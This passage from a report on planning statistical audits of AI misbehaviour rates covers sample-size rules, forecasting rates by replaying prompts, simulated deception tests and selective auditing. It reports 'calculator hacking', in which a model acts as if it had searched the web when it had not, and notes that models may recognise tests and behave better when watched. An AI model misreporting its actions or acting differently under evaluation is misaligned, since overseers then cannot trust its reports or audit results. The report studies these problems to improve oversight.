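pᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁zᵢₜ + vᵢ + uᵢₜ

uᵢₜ = φuᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

Here vᵢ is a lasting departure from the prediction and uᵢₜ is a temporary one. Each month, a share φ of the temporary departure carries over and a new shock εᵢₜ is added. *Parametric Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Multivariate Fay-Herriot Model* (2020) contrasts this stationary model, in which temporary departures fade, with a 2002 model by Datta and colleagues in which they follow a random walk, so φ equals 1 and shocks never fade. *Temporal M-quantile models and robust bias-corrected small area predictors* (2024) instead gives past observations time-based weights in a regression and does not assume a distribution for the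 domain effects.

Tam (2026), in *Dynamic Mini–Max Design and Sequential HB Inference for Repeated Surveys*, uses such a model to plan each round as well as to analyse it. Each estimate is an average of the direct estimate, the covariate's prediction and a prediction from the previous round, with more weight on the more precise sources. A simplified version shows what this could do to the minimum-size rule. If last month's estimate had a mean squared error of M and the rate typically moves by δ in a month, history contributes 1/(M + δ²) to the precision, and the rule becomes

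n ≥ S²(1/τ² − 1/σ² − 1/(M + δ²))

If σ is 1 point and last month's error and the monthly movement are each 0.5 points, the minimum for companionship falls from 873 reviews to 291. The lower figure is too low because last month's estimate already contains some of the covariate's prediction, so that information enters the formula twice.

The smaller sample also makes sudden changes harder to detect. Suppose companionship's true rate jumps from 3% to 5%, while the covariate's prediction and last month's estimate both stay at 3%. With 291 reviews, the domain's own data get a quarter of the weight, so the new estimate averages 3.5%. With 873 reviews and without last month's estimate, it averages 4.5%. The time-series model saves the most reviews when rates are stable, but audits are partly meant to detect changes.

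Tam's method produced modest savings in a test that used Australian census data for one round and simulated data for three more. It reduced the sample from 42,018 people to 40,251 and the cost by about 6.3%. Its intervals for changes between rounds contained the true value in every replication, compared with 82% to 96% for the classical intervals, which suggests that Tam's intervals were wider than necessary. The method also estimates how strongly rates persist by comparing many strata across rounds. An earlier labour-force example had 55 strata, whereas an organisation with six domains has only six pairs of rates a month.

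Planners of a repeated survey have to decide how many people to interview again, because asking the same people twice makes the estimate of change more precise. Transcripts don't recur, but an organisation can create a similar overlap by running last month's prompts through a new model.

### New releases and new domains

Before OpenAI released new models, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in the replies. The result estimates the new model's process rate under recent use, and is a forecast if use doesn't change much.

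Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But those forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

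The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and production. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method also regenerates one reply at a time, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model over a long conversation.

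These forecasts are a good source of anticipated rates for an audit planner who allows a margin for error. The average forecast based on recent traffic was off by a factor of 1.75. If companionship's true rate were 1.75 times the anticipated 3%, a direct estimate would need 1,990 reviews instead of 1,164.

Replaying prompts also makes the comparison between two models more precise. With 861 separate companionship transcripts for each model, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 0.82 points. If reviewers instead label both models' replies to the same 861 prompts, and the labels have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.58 points. Last month's human labels already supply one of the two labels in each pair, provided reviewers judge only the reply to the shared prompt and not the whole conversation.

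Releases are not the only reason to re-plan. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes came between deployments. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment. The organisation should therefore update its anticipated rates every month, and do more after a release:

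- Treat transcripts from before and after the release as separate strata, so that the estimate doesn't average two models.
- Recheck the judge against fresh human labels before using its old error rates.
- Raise σ and restart any rolling window or time-series model.

Separate strata make each estimate less precise. If a mid-month release splits the 861 companionship reviews in half, each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.82 points.

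A new domain has no earlier rate to plan from. A small area model can predict its rate from covariates, if they are available, but Kawano and colleagues say it is an open question when such predictions are reliable without any labels. An organisation that samples after the month closes could include the domain in the next plan, but a product launched on the third of the month would then run for weeks without an audit.

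Holding back 240 reviews avoids this delay. The minimum sample sizes without the finite-population correction total 2,118, so the budget can cover them and the reserve with 42 reviews left over. Giving those 42 to the coding agent would raise its sample from 60 to 102. Reviewers could read 60 of the new product's transcripts in its first week, for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful transcript if the rate were 5%. In months without a launch, the reserved reviews can go back to the three domains with the smallest samples.

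### Tests on simulated conversations

Invented conversations can test a system before it has any users, but they come from a different population from real ones. Fogliato and colleagues built their deception audit from 120 scenarios, five for each combination of six kinds of deception and four situations. One language model played the user, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was both the system under test and the judge. The reported rate describes the conversations produced by this design, which gives each kind of deception and each situation equal weight, whatever its share of real traffic.

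The share of compliant conversations ranged from 77% when the user stated something false to 87% when the user asked for an official account. Reweighting the four situations to match real traffic could therefore give any rate in that range. It would also assume that the simulated user behaves like real users, but replacing the model that played the user raised the overall rate from 82% to above 90%, with the same system under test.

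Fogliato and colleagues explain that running more conversations reduces uncertainty only about the designed population. A claim about deployment needs a separate argument connecting that population to deployment, and the generated scenarios must cover real use adequately. A safety team can use the test to find failures and compare versions, but using its rate as a direct estimate in the audit would add a bias of unknown size.

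The model under test may also detect that a conversation is invented, and if it behaves better when it detects a test, the audit will understate the harm. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as evaluations or real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. For simulated deployments built from real conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

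Outside auditors usually have no access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but these old, real conversations still gave useful rough estimates.

### Selective auditing

Some organisations need to catch harmful output as it occurs rather than estimate its rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that limits the share of an AI system's errors that go unreviewed. The guarantee holds however the system and its users change.

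Each decision arrives with a confidence score. A reviewer checks every decision below a threshold and a random share g of those above it. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises so that reviewers see more. When a check below the threshold finds one, the threshold falls slightly. If α is the permitted share of unaudited errors and η controls the size of the adjustments, the expected number of unaudited errors divided by the expected total differs from α by at most

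(1/η + 1/g)/(expected number of errors)

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on two collections of responses to unsafe requests. People had judged 30% of the responses unsafe in the first collection and 21% in the second. The share of unaudited errors stayed close to the limit on the first collection, but slightly exceeded it on the second for some versions of the method.

Harm in the running example is far rarer. With η and g both at 0.01, the bound is 1.3 percentage points for the whole log, which contains about 15,300 harmful transcripts. For school tutoring alone, which contains 15, the bound is more than 1,300 points, which is meaningless. A version that limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions works better when errors are rare, but an organisation whose overall rate is already below the limit could meet it without reading any transcripts.

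The audit budget is also too small to cover every transcript the judge flags. The judge flags about 45,000 of the month's transcripts, and reading all of them would catch about 90% of the harm, but with a budget of 2,400, reviewers could read only about one in 19.

A limit for the whole stream also does not protect individual domains. If α is 10%, about 1,530 harmful transcripts can go unread, which is more than medical information and school tutoring produce together. Analysts can use the spot checks to estimate rates because the chances of selection are known, but a 1% spot check would select only about 15 tutoring transcripts a month. An organisation that runs selective auditing still needs a planned sample in each domain whose rate it wants to know.
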